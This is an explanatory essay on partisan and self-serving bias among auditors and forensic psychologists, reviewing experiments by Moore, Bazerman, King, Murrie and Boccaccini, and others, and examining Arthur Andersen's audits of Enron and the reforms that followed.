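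The agents also wrote down a private valuation for the experimenter and were told to make it as impartial as they could. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued E-Settle at $14 million, and agents earned an extra $3 if their private figure came within $3 million of that. The bonus gave anyone knowingly exaggerating for their side a reason to stop.

| | Sellers' agents | Buyers' agents |
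|---|---|---|
| Average private valuation | $17.6 million | $9.8 million |
| Actual bias (difference from the experts) | +$3.6 million | −$4.2 million |
| Bias the agents admitted to | +$0.89 million | −$0.13 million |

The two sides' private figures were $7.8 million apart. In public, the agents had also named the most the buyer should pay and the least the seller should accept, and the midpoints of those ranges were about $7.1 million apart. So the agents moved no closer together when they stopped speaking for a side, which suggests they believed much of what they had said. Moore and colleagues concede that some agents may only have wanted to be consistent with their public statements.

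Sellers' agents admitted to about a quarter of their bias, and buyers' agents to about 3% of theirs. Moore and colleagues write that the sellers' agents were $2.9 million above the experts, which doesn't match the average of $17.6 million they also report. Even if the gap was only $2.9 million, these agents admitted to less than a third of their bias. The answer scale also stopped at $3 million in either direction, so an agent who was off by $6 million couldn't say so. But the average answers were far below that limit, so it can explain only part of the difference between the agents' actual and admitted bias.

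On a scale from 0 to 10, the agents rated their own bias at 4.6 on average. They recognised that they were biased but badly underestimated how much. This is a weaker claim than saying that the bias was unconscious.

The agents were also poor judges of when they were right. They could bet on their private valuation, which doubled the bonus to $6 but required them to be within $1.5 million of the experts. In the third experiment, which used the same company and 112 new participants, 57% of agents took the bet and only 25% were close enough to win it. Even counting those who were right to decline, the agents' betting decisions were not reliably better than a coin toss.

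### Pay mattered less than taking a side

In the second experiment, Moore and colleagues also varied the agents' pay, expecting that a larger financial interest would produce more bias. Some agents received a fixed $9. Others received $3 plus a share that depended on the sale price, so that at a price of $16 million the seller's agent would earn $11 and the buyer's agent $10. To simulate the hope of future business, the rest received $3 plus whatever their principal, the buyer or seller they worked for, chose to give them afterwards, up to $10.

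The form of pay made no significant difference to the private valuations. Agents on the fixed fee favoured their own side even though they had nothing to gain from doing so and could earn $3 for being accurate. In the third experiment, where every agent had the fixed fee, sellers' agents valued the company at $16.5 million on average, compared with $11.3 million for buyers' agents.

The third experiment varied how well agents knew their principals. Some never met them, some sat next to them and exchanged only paperwork, and some first spent a few minutes chatting about home towns and hobbies. This made no significant difference either. Agents who never met their principals leaned towards them by $1.4 million on average, compared with $3.5 million for the others, but that gap could be due to chance (p = .11).

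These results are good evidence that the bias doesn't need a financial motive, but weak evidence that money doesn't make it worse. Each pay scheme had only nine or ten agents on each side, and their valuations varied widely. By a rough calculation from the reported spread, pay would have had to change the gap between the sides by about $8 million for the effect to show up clearly, and the whole gap was only $7.8 million. Only a few dollars were at stake, whereas an audit partner may be afraid of losing a client worth millions.

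Pay did seem to affect what agents told their principals. About half of those on fixed or price-based pay endorsed the principal's figure, but only 17% of those hoping for future business did. The others suggested changes, and two-thirds of these suggestions were for a more extreme figure. They apparently tried to win repeat business by offering advice. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because one of the two statistics given for it, a chi-square of 4.89, corresponds to a p value of about .09, not the printed "< .05".

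"Self-serving" may therefore be the wrong name for this bias. Moore and colleagues say it hardly fits the agents on a fixed fee, who gained nothing by serving their principals, and they think these agents were responding to someone whose wishes were obvious. "Partisan bias" would describe this better. The distinction affects the choice of remedy, because a flat fee should reduce a bias that comes from self-interest but may do little about one that comes from working for somebody. Changing whom the assessor answers to, as a later trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat did, would make more sense in the second case.

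Part of the effect may come from anchoring, people's tendency to shift their estimates towards a number they have just considered, rather than from loyalty. The agents saw their principal's valuation before giving their own, and their private figures followed the principals' public ones quite closely (a correlation of .63). Anchoring isn't the whole explanation, because the difference between the sides remained after a statistical adjustment for it. But it is a realistic problem for auditors, who also start from the client's figures.

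The effect on the auditors was much smaller than the effect on the agents. The gap between the sides was about 1.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual answers vary) in the second experiment and 1.0 in the third, but only about 0.4 among the auditors. Professional training may have protected the auditors, or one line on a questionnaire about who had hired them may have been too weak to create much loyalty. If the second explanation is right, a real client would have more influence.

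### The argument that independence is impossible

Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein had made a bolder claim in 1997, in MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*. They wrote that under the existing system it was "psychologically impossible for auditors to maintain their objectivity", and that even the most honest auditors would therefore sometimes fail. Their argument runs as follows:

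1. Accounting standards are often flexible or ambiguous, so auditors have to use their judgement.
2. Auditors have an interest in approving the accounts, because the client hires them, pays them and can dismiss them.
3. People with an interest in a conclusion have an unconscious self-serving bias, which usually enters when they form a judgement, before they report anything.
4. Because they don't notice the bias, appeals to conscience and threats of punishment won't remove it.
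5. So auditors can't be impartial while clients hire and fire them, however honest they are.

Few people would dispute that the standards are ambiguous or that auditors have an interest in keeping their clients. Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein add that competition had strengthened that interest. Firms had once billed a junior auditor's time at about four times its cost, but by the 1990s they commonly charged less than twice the cost, and sometimes less than the cost itself to win a client from a rival. A firm that loses money in the first year or two has to keep the client long enough to earn it back. Many firms also sold consulting services to their audit clients, and these were often far more profitable than the audits.

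They also explain why the harm to investors has so little effect on the auditor. Like the tank inspector, an auditor knows the managers whom an unfavorable report would hurt, but not the outsiders whom a falsely favorable report would hurt. The loss of a client is immediate, while a lawsuit may be years away. A company's accounts also tend to get worse gradually, which allows the drift that the theory of moral seduction later described.

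The evidence for unconscious bias came mainly from experiments in which students argued over a motorcycle accident. Paying participants for accurate guesses about the judge's award did not measurably reduce the bias, and neither did having them write an essay arguing the other side's case. The essay result is odd, because having people list the weaknesses in their own case worked well. People may be able to argue an opponent's case well without applying any of it to their own.

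The claim about punishment is the weakest step, because an incentive can reduce a bias that a person hasn't noticed. An auditor who fears being sued may count more of the stock or ask a colleague for a second opinion, and either could correct a bias the auditor never suspected. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that none of their participants faced punishment for fraud, and call this perhaps the most serious limit on applying their results to real life. They reply that the pressures towards bias are immediate while legal penalties are distant and uncertain, so the penalties are unlikely to offset the pressures. That seems right, but it supports making penalties quicker and more certain as much as it supports giving up on them.

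The conclusion is also stronger than the premises justify, because a tendency to lean one way doesn't make impartial judgement impossible. In the 2010 experiment, auditors working for the company still rejected its accounts 71% of the time. Independence is probably impossible if it means that the client has no influence at all, but so is every other kind of perfect objectivity. It is more useful for people who rely on audits to know how large the client's influence is.

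The article opens with Phar-Mor, a chain of discount drugstores that overstated its earnings by $985 million in three years. Its auditors at Coopers & Lybrand failed to detect this. According to the investors who sued, the partner in charge was eager for business because his firm had passed him over for extra profit-sharing after he sold too few of its services. That gives him a motive, but Phar-Mor had inflated its inventory figures, which could have deceived even an unbiased auditor, so the case doesn't show whether bias caused the failure.

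Bazerman and Loewenstein made the argument to the Securities and Exchange Commission. In *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, they wrote, "Forget about the likes of better training or stronger sanctions," and said the only solution was to eliminate the conflicts of interest. They began with partners at PricewaterhouseCoopers who had kept investments in companies that the firm audited, despite a rule against it and advance warning of an inspection. This is an odd example for a theory about ambiguous evidence, because the rule was clear.

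### King's trust game

In *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game*, King (2000) objected that the 1997 evidence didn't come from auditing and ignored auditors' ties to one another. He designed a game for 44 pairs of business students. Each pair had a "manager" and an "auditor", although the students never saw those words.

In each round the manager held money that belonged to an investor, and stole 48%, 70% or 88% of it. At the same time, the auditor guessed how much the manager would steal. A higher guess led to a more thorough audit, which cost more but was more likely to catch the theft. If the audit missed it, the auditor might owe damages, which rose with the amount stolen. When the auditor trusted the manager and the manager took the least, the auditor could expect to earn about 22 points and the manager 47. If the manager took the most instead,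 the manager could expect 66 points and the auditor could expect to lose about 4. Auditors learned what their managers had done only after 18 or 19 rounds.

In some sessions, King had the pair first play five "get acquainted" rounds in which the manager could build a reputation for honesty at no cost. In these sessions the manager could also send messages promising to take the least. King also varied whether the auditors formed a group. In some sessions they wore name tags, chose a team name and worked on a quiz together, and they knew that whoever had the highest damages would have their name posted on the board.

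| Setting | Auditor trusted the manager | Manager took the least | Manager took the most |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promises, no team | 42% | 24% | 46% |
| Promises only | 68% | 24% | 62% |
| Team only | 31% | 41% | 34% |
| Promises and team | 48% | 25% | 51% |

King defines self-serving bias as any trust above the 42% in the first row. Promises raised trust to 68%, although managers who could make promises stole more. The team brought trust back down to 48%. King concludes that group ties can neutralise the bias and that auditors can therefore be independent.

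But neutralising the bias in this sense only returns auditors to their starting point, where they were already too trusting. With both promises and a team, they trusted the manager about twice as often as the manager deserved. With a team alone, they were too suspicious. Each setting also had only 11 pairs, and the main analysis treats the roughly 200 rounds they played as separate observations. King reports that the pattern is the same, though less significant, when he analyses people rather than rounds.

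It is also doubtful that the game measures self-serving bias. The auditors had no ambiguous accounts to interpret, and trusting a thief cost them money, so their mistake looks more like gullibility than a bias in their own favour. The team treatment combined companionship with the threat of public embarrassment, and the results can't separate their effects. If the threat caused the improvement, the game is evidence that a penalty can reduce a bias, which the 1997 argument denies.

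Some evidence supports King's narrower point that loyalty to other auditors can compete with loyalty to the client. Moore and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which auditors who felt accountable to the client were more likely to issue a favourable report than those who felt accountable to people in their own firm. Whether accountability to colleagues helps depends on the firm, because those colleagues may want to keep the client too.

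### Later experiments on working auditors

Koch, Weber and Wüstemann (2007), in *Can auditors be independent?*, tested the 1997 claim on 72 German auditors with at least two years' experience. Larger German companies have a supervisory board separate from their management. The researchers could therefore tell some auditors that their client was the management, which wanted aggressive accounting, and others that it was the board, which preferred conservative accounting.

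On the whole, the auditors assessed the evidence sceptically and gave unbiased opinions except under certain conditions. Auditors who felt a strong financial incentive were at risk of giving a biased opinion, but answering to the supervisory board reduced that risk. Those who felt strong psychological pressure tended to favour management unless they were experienced.

Koch and colleagues distinguished tasks about what to believe, such as weighing evidence, from tasks about what to do, such as issuing an opinion. The auditors were sceptical when weighing evidence, and this seemed to protect the opinions they issued. This finding fits poorly with the idea that bias enters mainly when auditors form their judgements. However, the researchers measured felt pressure with a questionnaire after the experiment, so an auditor who had sided with management may have reported more pressure in order to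 explain that choice.

Experience doesn't protect auditors from bias in every study. Messier and Schmidt (2018) gave auditors a set of accounts containing errors that offset one another. Experienced auditors were more likely than others to insist on correcting the errors fully when the client applied no pressure, but under pressure they were more likely to let the errors stand. Experience may teach auditors both what the rules require and what keeps a client happy. Moore and colleagues found that experience made no difference, so the three studies disagree about its effect.

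The kind of pressure also matters. Audit firms have marketed themselves on client satisfaction since the 1980s, according to an account of an experiment by Christopher Koch and Steven Salterio from the Smith School of Business at Queen's University in Canada. In the experiment, auditors who felt closer to the client proposed smaller corrections to its accounts, as did auditors under explicit pressure, according to Newswise. But auditors who thought the pressure was so intense that it threatened their image of themselves as independent professionals proposed larger corrections, so a friendly client may be a greater danger to an audit than a bullying one.

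*The Elaboration Likelihood Model*, a review of experiments on cooperative clients, found that a client's cooperation on the issue at hand swayed only auditors who lacked the motivation to think carefully about it. A history of cooperation tended to bias even highly motivated auditors. This supports the 1997 article's concern about long relationships between auditors and clients, but not its claim that no auditor can escape the bias.

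In *Mitigating the Influence of Motivated Reasoning on Auditor Judgment*, a working paper last revised in February 2026, Zhou calls motivated reasoning prevalent in auditing and says that evidence on how to reduce it remains limited. A single experiment can seldom recruit more than about a hundred experienced auditors. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, would therefore help to settle how large the effect is, but they are still scarce in experimental research on auditing.

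Replications are scarce too, and nobody appears to have published a direct one of the Big Four experiment. The closest is Dawson and Reisch's *The Objectivity of Accountants' Judgments* (2016), which repeated a 1995 study by Lawrence Ponemon. Ponemon had asked accountants to value the stock that a wholesaler lost in a fire. Those working for the wholesaler gave significantly higher estimates than the others, and those working for its insurer gave significantly lower ones. Dawson and Reisch gave the task to accounting students, and the averages for the two sides were almost the same, at $6.29 million and $6.24 million. Paying a percentage instead of a fixed fee made no significant difference. But they had to discard 103 of the 222 responses, many because they were incomplete or made no sense, and the remaining estimates varied enormously. Because the students struggled with the calculation,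 we can learn little from the study about whether accountants are biased.

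## Forensic psychologists scoring the same offenders for opposing sides

Forensic psychologists assess people for the courts. In American trials each side often hires its own, so two psychologists working for opposing sides may assess the same person. Researchers have used this to study adversarial allegiance, in which an expert's opinion shifts towards the side that hired them.

Under "sexually violent predator" laws, twenty US states can keep a sex offender in a mental hospital after he has served his sentence if they consider him likely to reoffend, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*. In 2008 Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues collected scores on a psychopathy test from 23 trials in Texas. Prosecution experts scored offenders about one standard deviation higher than defence experts did (d = 1.03), as Short (2024) reports in *An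 Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness*. But lawyers choose their experts, so the two groups may have differed before anyone hired them.

### The same four files

To remove that possibility, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment, reported in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* They offered practising forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training on two risk instruments if they would later score case files. Of the 118 who attended the two-day course, 108 came back and were paid $400 for what they thought was a real consultation.

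Each expert first spent about 15 minutes with a lawyer. He told a random half of them that he worked for the defence, and the rest that he worked for a special prosecution unit. He remarked to the defence group that not every sex offender poses a high risk, and told the prosecution group that the men his unit brought to trial were more likely than most to reoffend. He hinted at future work to both groups.

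The experts then scored the same four offenders using real court and prison records and an invented interview transcript. Only four experts guessed that the consultation was fake, and the researchers discarded their data.

One instrument was the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which has 20 items worth up to two points each and a usual threshold for psychopathy of 30. Several items require judgement, such as whether a man is superficially charming. The Static-99R requires less judgement because its ten items are mostly matters of record, such as the offender's age and previous sexual offences. Its maximum score is 12.

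| | PCL-R | Static-99R |
|---|---|---|
| Effect size (d) | 0.55 to 0.85 | 0.14 to 0.42 |
| Chance that a random prosecution expert scores higher than a random defence expert | 65% to 73% | 54% to 62% |
| Pairs in which the prosecution expert scored higher by more than two standard errors | 29% | 18% to 20% |

The middle row is calculated from the effect sizes and assumes bell-shaped scores. Without any allegiance effect, it would be 50%. On the PCL-R, the effect was about three points in each of three cases. The fourth offender scored very low on psychopathy, which left less room for a difference. Short calls the Static-99R effects non-significant, but the blog post *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013) reports that one of the four cases reached significance.

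For the bottom row, the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as if each pair had met in court. Two standard errors on the PCL-R is about six points, enough to move a man's score from 25 to above the threshold. In Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, Boccaccini says normal variation should produce a gap that large in fewer than 3% of pairs.

That benchmark makes the effect look larger than it was, because these experts also disagreed widely with others on their own side. In one case, prosecution experts' scores ranged from about 12 to 35 and defence experts' from about 17 to 34. By a rough calculation from the effect sizes, about 17% of pairs would have differed by more than six points in that direction even without allegiance. Allegiance probably raised that share to 29%, which is still serious for an offender whose freedom depends on the score.

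### How many experts shifted

The 29% is a share of pairs, so it doesn't mean that 29% of the experts were biased. Murrie notes in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* that some experts showed no bias in their scoring. This is plausible, but the experiment can't show how many, because each expert scored a file for only one side and nobody knows what score that expert would have given for the other. The three-point gap could mean that every expert shifted their scores by a point and a half, or that a quarter of them shifted by six points and the rest didn't shift.

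The researchers tested whether experience, specialty or attitudes towards sex offenders predicted which experts would shift, and none did. A handful of extreme partisans couldn't account for the result either. Like the experiment on Big Four auditors, the study had no neutral group, so it can't show whether the prosecution's experts exaggerated the risk, the defence's played it down, or both.

It is also uncertain whether the shift was unconscious. The lawyer had hinted at more work, and nobody paid the experts extra for accuracy, so some may have knowingly given him what he wanted. In *Can Juries Rely on Forensic Experts?* (Childress, 2013), Murrie said he believes the bias is unconscious. But he and Boccaccini were more cautious in a later review. According to *Adversarial allegiance* (2015), a blog post about the review, they thought team loyalty, selective attention to confirming evidence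 and the wish to earn money could all contribute, depending on the expert and the situation.

### The bias blind spot

After the study, Murrie and Boccaccini sent the participants their scores and asked who was most vulnerable to allegiance. Public-sector clinicians named private practitioners, older experts named younger ones, and newcomers named experienced ones. Murrie told Childress that everybody agreed allegiance was a problem, but "almost nobody thought that it was their problem."

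The bias blind spot is the tendency to see bias more readily in others than in oneself. It arises partly because people use different evidence for the two judgements. They judge colleagues by results, so they notice when an expert whom prosecutors always hire finds a high risk in every case. They judge themselves by introspection, and if their bias is unconscious, they find only a sincere effort to be fair.

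The experts' failure to recognise their own bias is partly understandable. Someone who gave an offender 28 points when the average was 25 might simply be a strict scorer, which is believable because experts on the same side also disagreed widely. But the two sides' scores differed, so at least some experts must have been affected by which side they were working for.

The blind spot is a problem for any remedy that asks experts to monitor their own bias. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* describes surveys in which forensic experts recommended using willpower and introspection to counter bias, but the blind spot is a failure of introspection. Tess Neal and Stanley Brodsky also found that psychologists who were more deeply socialised into the profession believed more strongly in their own objectivity.

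### Experts who choose their side

Random assignment rules out prior attitudes as the cause of the gap in the 2013 experiment, but those attitudes may widen the gap in real cases. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists who practised where the death penalty was legal. She asked whether they would evaluate a defendant in a capital case for the prosecution, the defence or the court, and measured their support for the death penalty on a nine-point scale.

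| Would accept capital cases from | Psychologists | Average support for the death penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution, defence and court | 140 | 3.33 |
| Nobody | 42 | 2.69 |
| Defence only, or defence and court | 18 | 2.04 |
| Court only | 6 | 3.24 |
| Prosecution only, or prosecution and court | 0 | – |

Nobody worked only for the prosecution, although Neal had expected strong supporters of the death penalty to do so. Strong opponents were more likely to work selectively for the defence or to refuse capital cases altogether. As a result, the experts who take capital cases are slightly more favourable to the death penalty than those who refuse, although both groups mostly dislike it.

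Self-selection seems real but modest, since two-thirds of the psychologists said they would work for anyone. However, Neal asked what people would do in an unusually divisive kind of case, and didn't test whether their attitudes affected their findings. Her survey also didn't cover lawyers' choices, which may matter more. A lawyer can look for a sympathetic expert and, if the report is still unhelpful, not call that expert to testify.

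Selection probably doesn't explain all of the difference between the gap of 1.03 in the Texas trials and the gap of 0.85 or less in the experiment. Real experts may deal with a lawyer for weeks or months and can choose whom to interview, so allegiance itself is probably stronger in real cases than it was after a 15-minute meeting.

### Later experiments

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the 2013 experiment, and the original team would struggle to run one. "We're pretty sure they'll never believe us again," Boccaccini told Pacific Standard. Later researchers have tested the idea on other tasks, with mixed results.

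Bradley McAuliff and Jeana Arter randomly assigned 100 experts on witness suggestibility to the prosecution or defence in a simulated child abuse case. When the police had questioned the child in a highly suggestive way, the experts' side did not affect what they planned to emphasise in court. When the questioning was better, they favoured their own side. This fits Kunda's account, in which people give up a convenient conclusion if they can't find evidence to support it. The title of Palo Alto University's summary of the study, *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*, gets this backwards. The experts' side also had no significant effect on how they rated the child's accuracy or the quality of the interview.

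Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, found a similar split between the evidence people stressed and the verdict they gave. They recruited 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany who knew how experts judge whether a statement is credible. Each read the same ambiguous abuse case on behalf of the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court.

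Participants working for the defence rated the allegation's credibility at about 20 out of 100 on average, compared with 27 for those working for the victim's lawyer and 28 for those working for the court. The differences were not statistically significant (p = .060). Those working for the defence chose more evidence against the allegation than those working for the victim's lawyer, and the effect of the client on the choice of evidence just reached significance (p = .047). The two p-values are too close to treat one result as a failure and the other as a success. German experts must rule out every other explanation before they call a statement credible, which kept all the ratings low and left little room for the sides to differ.

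Otzipka and Volbert also describe a failed replication. Sauerland and colleagues had produced allegiance by giving mock experts letters from opposing sides, but Arbiyah and colleagues could not reproduce the effect with the same materials. Short did find allegiance among 82 people judging whether a police interrogation was coercive. But each side's participants also read that side's materials, so good arguments may have persuaded them without any loyalty to the client.

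### Tighter instruments and structured methods

The smaller effect on the Static-99R suggests that replacing judgement with recorded facts reduces allegiance. But an expert still has to explain the score to a court. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarises a survey of how evaluators do this. Those who worked for the defence tended to favour five-year reoffending rates from routine groups of offenders, while those working for the prosecution tended to favour ten-year rates from high-risk groups. Ten-year rates are higher because the offenders have had longer to reoffend.

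Two evaluators can describe the same score differently and both be accurate. A strict scoring instrument helps protect the measurement from bias, but evaluators can still choose the threshold and the wording. A court could limit some of this discretion by setting the comparison group and time period before anyone calculates a score. However, the survey can't separate the effects of allegiance from those of selection, because the evaluators weren't randomly assigned to sides.

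Structuring the expert's reasoning has worked less well. Half of Otzipka and Volbert's participants used the analysis of competing hypotheses, a method that Richards Heuer developed for intelligence analysts. They listed the evidence in a table, marked whether each item fitted each explanation, and favoured the explanation with the least evidence against it. The method had no significant effect on their ratings or on the evidence they stressed. It may come too late to prevent bias, because the person filling in the table also decides what goes into it.

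Sauerland and colleagues did not reduce bias by asking people to consider evidence on both sides or by giving them alternative scenarios. These results contrast with Babcock and Loewenstein's finding that negotiators became less biased after listing the weaknesses in their own case. Short found no benefit from reminding people of an expert's duty to the court, although 38 participants were too few to detect a modest one.

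### Hiding the client or removing the sides

Hiding who retained the expert has a stronger rationale, since the 2013 experiment created allegiance by changing only who the experts believed had hired them. The University of Virginia clinic where Murrie works offers evaluations in which a case manager keeps the lawyer's identity from the evaluator, according to the Institute of Law, Psychiatry and Public Policy's *Innovative Referral Strategies*. The institute gives no data on whether this changes the findings.

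Blinding can also fail if the documents or the lawyer's questions reveal which side requested the evaluation. It doesn't suit some work, such as looking for reasons to spare a defendant the death penalty, and it doesn't stop a lawyer from withholding an unwelcome report. The clinic's other suggestion, a joint request from both lawyers, should make withholding a report harder because both sides would know about the evaluation.

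Some Australian courts let each side keep its expert but make the experts work out their differences, a procedure called "hot tubbing". Perillo, Perillo and colleagues (2021) tested a version in which opposing experts wrote a joint report before testifying. It did not reduce the gap between the sides, which was very large (d = 1.87). But the researchers had assigned participants to the side they already favoured, so this figure reflects both allegiance and selection, and is weak evidence of how far a client can sway a neutral expert. Only 48 of the original 93 participants stayed until the testimony.

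Murrie has also recommended court-appointed experts, who work for neither side, though they may still have leanings of their own. In the Static-99R survey, evaluators from state agencies reported scores closer to those of prosecution experts than to those of defence experts. In Otzipka and Volbert's experiment, participants working for the court found the case harder than those working for the defence did (48 against 35 on a 100-point scale), perhaps because only the court's letter set out the evidence on both sides.

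Court appointment doesn't remove honest disagreement either. *Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (The Jury Expert, 2013) describes how Hawaii's courts appoint three independent evaluators in each case. In a 2012 study of these cases, Gowensmith, Murrie and Boccaccini found that all three agreed on whether a defendant was competent to stand trial in 71% of initial evaluations. Adversarial allegiance can't explain the disagreement in the other 29%, because there were no opposing clients. With three independent opinions, a judge can at least see how uncertain the question is, whereas a disagreement between two hired experts could reflect either a hard case or who was paying them.

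## Arthur Andersen, Enron and the reform of auditing

Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron for 16 years, far longer than the 15 minutes or so that the forensic experts in the 2013 experiment spent with the lawyer who had hired them. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after admitting that its accounts had been wrong, and Andersen collapsed the following year.

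### How Andersen came to approve the accounts

By the late 1990s more than 100 Andersen staff worked on Enron, many of them in Enron's own Houston offices, according to the Fifth Circuit appeals court's opinion in *United States v. Arthur Andersen LLP* (2004). David Duncan led the team from 1997. Andersen audited Enron's published accounts and also sold it consulting and internal auditing. Andersen took in $58 million from Enron in 2000 and expected $100 million the next year. Enron's chief accounting officer and treasurer had come from Andersen, as had dozens of their colleagues.

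Enron used special purpose entities, separate companies that kept some of its dealings off its balance sheet. Four of them, known as the Raptors, promised to pay Enron if certain investments lost value, which let Enron offset the losses in its accounts. But the Raptors' main asset was Enron stock, so their ability to pay depended on Enron's own share price.

By early 2001 Enron's stock and the investments were both falling, and two of the Raptors could not cover what they owed. Enron proposed to pool all four. For example, if two Raptors had $300 million to spare and the other two were $250 million short, Enron would have to report a $250 million loss if it counted them separately but no loss if it pooled them.

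Andersen's Professional Standards Group advised its audit teams on difficult questions. Two of the group's specialists, John Stewart and Carl Bass, concluded that Enron had to treat the entities separately, according to a colleague's testimony reported in Fox News' *Andersen Partner Duncan Pushed the Rules*. The Chicago head office told Duncan that pooling them was a "black and white" violation of accounting rules. His team accepted it anyway, and the losses did not appear in Enron's results for the first quarter of 2001.

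Bass had been objecting to Enron's accounting since 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Auditor Complained About Enron in 1999*. In 2000 he questioned a $50 million gain that Enron wanted to report on a deal with the video chain Blockbuster. Enron complained about him, and Fox News' *Andersen Whistleblower Was Removed* quotes a note by an Andersen executive: "Client sees need to replace Carl." Andersen took him off Enron matters in the spring of 2001. Enron had engaged in assessor shopping without changing firms.

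According to the Associated Press's *Accountants, Texas Board Still at Odds Over Enron*, Texas regulators later took away Bass's licence after deciding that his own audit work for Enron had broken professional standards, and he was still fighting that finding nearly a decade after the company collapsed.

### Moral seduction

*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses Andersen to illustrate moral seduction, the gradual and unnoticed effect of conflicts of interest on professionals. Most professionals sincerely regard complaints about such conflicts as ignorant or overblown. The paper traces the pressure on auditors to three features of the business, all of which were present in Andersen's work for Enron.

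Clients hire and fire their auditors, and are more likely to switch after a critical report. Auditors also take jobs with clients, so a junior auditor may check the work of a former boss while hoping to join the same company. Accounting firms sell other services too, which by 1999 produced 66% of the major firms' revenue and 70% of their profits. The audit had become partly a way to meet customers for them.

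These pressures lead to a cover-up in small steps. In the first year, an auditor accepts a practice that the rules barely allow. The next year the client goes slightly beyond what the rules allow, and objecting would mean admitting that last year's decision was doubtful. In the third year the auditor approves a clear violation, hoping that the client will fix it before anyone notices. By the fourth year, the auditor and the client are hiding what they did.

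Andersen's history closely matches the slippery slope that Moore and colleagues describe. Bass's first warnings date from 1999, the Blockbuster gain from 2000, the "black and white" violation from early 2001 and the shredding of documents from that October. But Moore and colleagues wrote with Enron in mind, so the match can't count as a test. Auditors who made one doubtful call and then refused the next are rarely written about, and without knowing how many there are, we can't say how often one doubtful call leads to another.

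Experiments on gradual misconduct have produced conflicting results. In a well-known one, participants who checked other people's estimates accepted exaggeration more readily when it grew slowly. Francesca Gino was an author of that study, so it needs independent confirmation. David Welsh and colleagues provided some in 2015, when they found that people cheated more if the reward for cheating rose in steps than if it jumped. But two years later, Nils Köbis and colleagues found the opposite in a bribery game. Their participants were more willing to commit one serious act of corruption than to approach it through minor ones, perhaps because a single bad act is easier to excuse than a series.

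### What Andersen's staff knew

Andersen is an awkward example for a theory of unconscious bias, because some of its staff plainly knew a good deal.

Duncan's head office in Chicago had told him that the rule wasn't ambiguous, so his case differs from that of an auditor who misreads an ambiguous rule without noticing. He may still have thought head office was being too strict. A colleague testified that he "pushed to excess on aggressive interpretation", which suggests he at least thought he was interpreting the rule. Whatever he believed, the firm as a whole can't claim ignorance, because its specialists had put their objections in writing.

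Andersen's conduct in October 2001 is harder to excuse. On 9 October Nancy Temple, an Andersen lawyer, wrote in her notes that an investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was "highly probable". The next day Michael Odom, a Houston partner, urged staff to follow the firm's document policy. He told them that if they destroyed something in the normal course and someone sued the next day, "that's great". On 25 October the Houston office sent away nearly 2,500 pounds of waste paper, when it usually sent less than 500 at a time. The shredding stopped when the SEC's subpoena arrived on 8 November.

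Temple also intervened over a press release in which Enron called a $1.01 billion charge "non-recurring". Andersen's Chicago staff had advised that the phrase was misleading, but Enron kept it. Temple suggested deleting from the emails the statement that Andersen had thought it misleading, which looks like deliberate concealment.

In its own, much milder account, Andersen acknowledged one error of judgement about one partnership and blamed Enron for withholding information about another (Accountancy Age, *Andersen Statement, 2 February 2002*, 2002). Morrison (2004), a retired accountant who had begun her career at Andersen, argued that staff had shredded duplicates, old magazines and requests for charitable donations before anyone had discussed a subpoena. Even if she is right about what they shredded, Temple's notes show that the lawyers already expected an investigation.

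A jury convicted Andersen of obstruction in June 2002. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the verdict in 2005, but only because the judge had misstated to the jury the criminal intent the crime required. The justices avoided judging the conduct itself (Perkins Coie, *U.S. Supreme Court Reverses Criminal Conviction*, 2005). Duncan, who had pleaded guilty, then withdrew his plea.

The shredding shows that people at Andersen feared an investigation in October, but not that they knew the accounts were wrong when they approved them. Moral seduction could explain the early approvals, and deliberate misconduct could explain the later ones. The theory of moral seduction allows for both. Honest disagreement explains very little of what Andersen did after the advice from Chicago.

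Andersen was not obviously worse than its rivals. Theodore Eisenberg and Jonathan Macey compared how often large companies had to correct their accounts and found no significant difference between Andersen's clients and those of the other big firms. If Andersen had simply employed more dishonest auditors, we would expect its clients to have made more corrections.

### Why reputation didn't protect Enron's investors

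Many economists expected reputation to keep auditors honest with little outside help. Linda DeAngelo gave the classic argument in 1981. A company hires a well-known auditor because investors trust the name. If the auditor approves false accounts for one client and investors find out, the auditor loses fees from its other clients too. The more clients a firm has, the more it stands to lose by protecting any one of them, so large firms should be the most independent.

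Andersen's worldwide revenue in 2001 was about $9.3 billion, and Enron's $58 million was roughly 0.6% of it. By DeAngelo's reasoning, Andersen should have been readily willing to lose Enron as a client. But Enron was Duncan's whole job, so he depended on the account far more than the firm did, and he was the one deciding whether to challenge the client. A firm's reputation protects investors only if the firm controls its partners. Andersen had a standards group for that purpose but let the partner override it.

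Penalties were also small and slow. Waste Management, another Andersen client, had overstated its earnings by $1.43 billion over five years. In June 2001 Andersen settled with the SEC over those audits for $7 million, then the largest such payment the SEC had obtained. Andersen earned about that much from Enron every six weeks. In 1995, Congress had reduced what accounting firms could owe in shareholder lawsuits by making them liable in most cases only for their own share of the damage.

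Andersen eventually suffered an enormous reputational penalty, and clients deserted the firm within months. This supports DeAngelo's belief that investors and companies care about an auditor's name, but the threat of such a penalty had not stopped the audit team.

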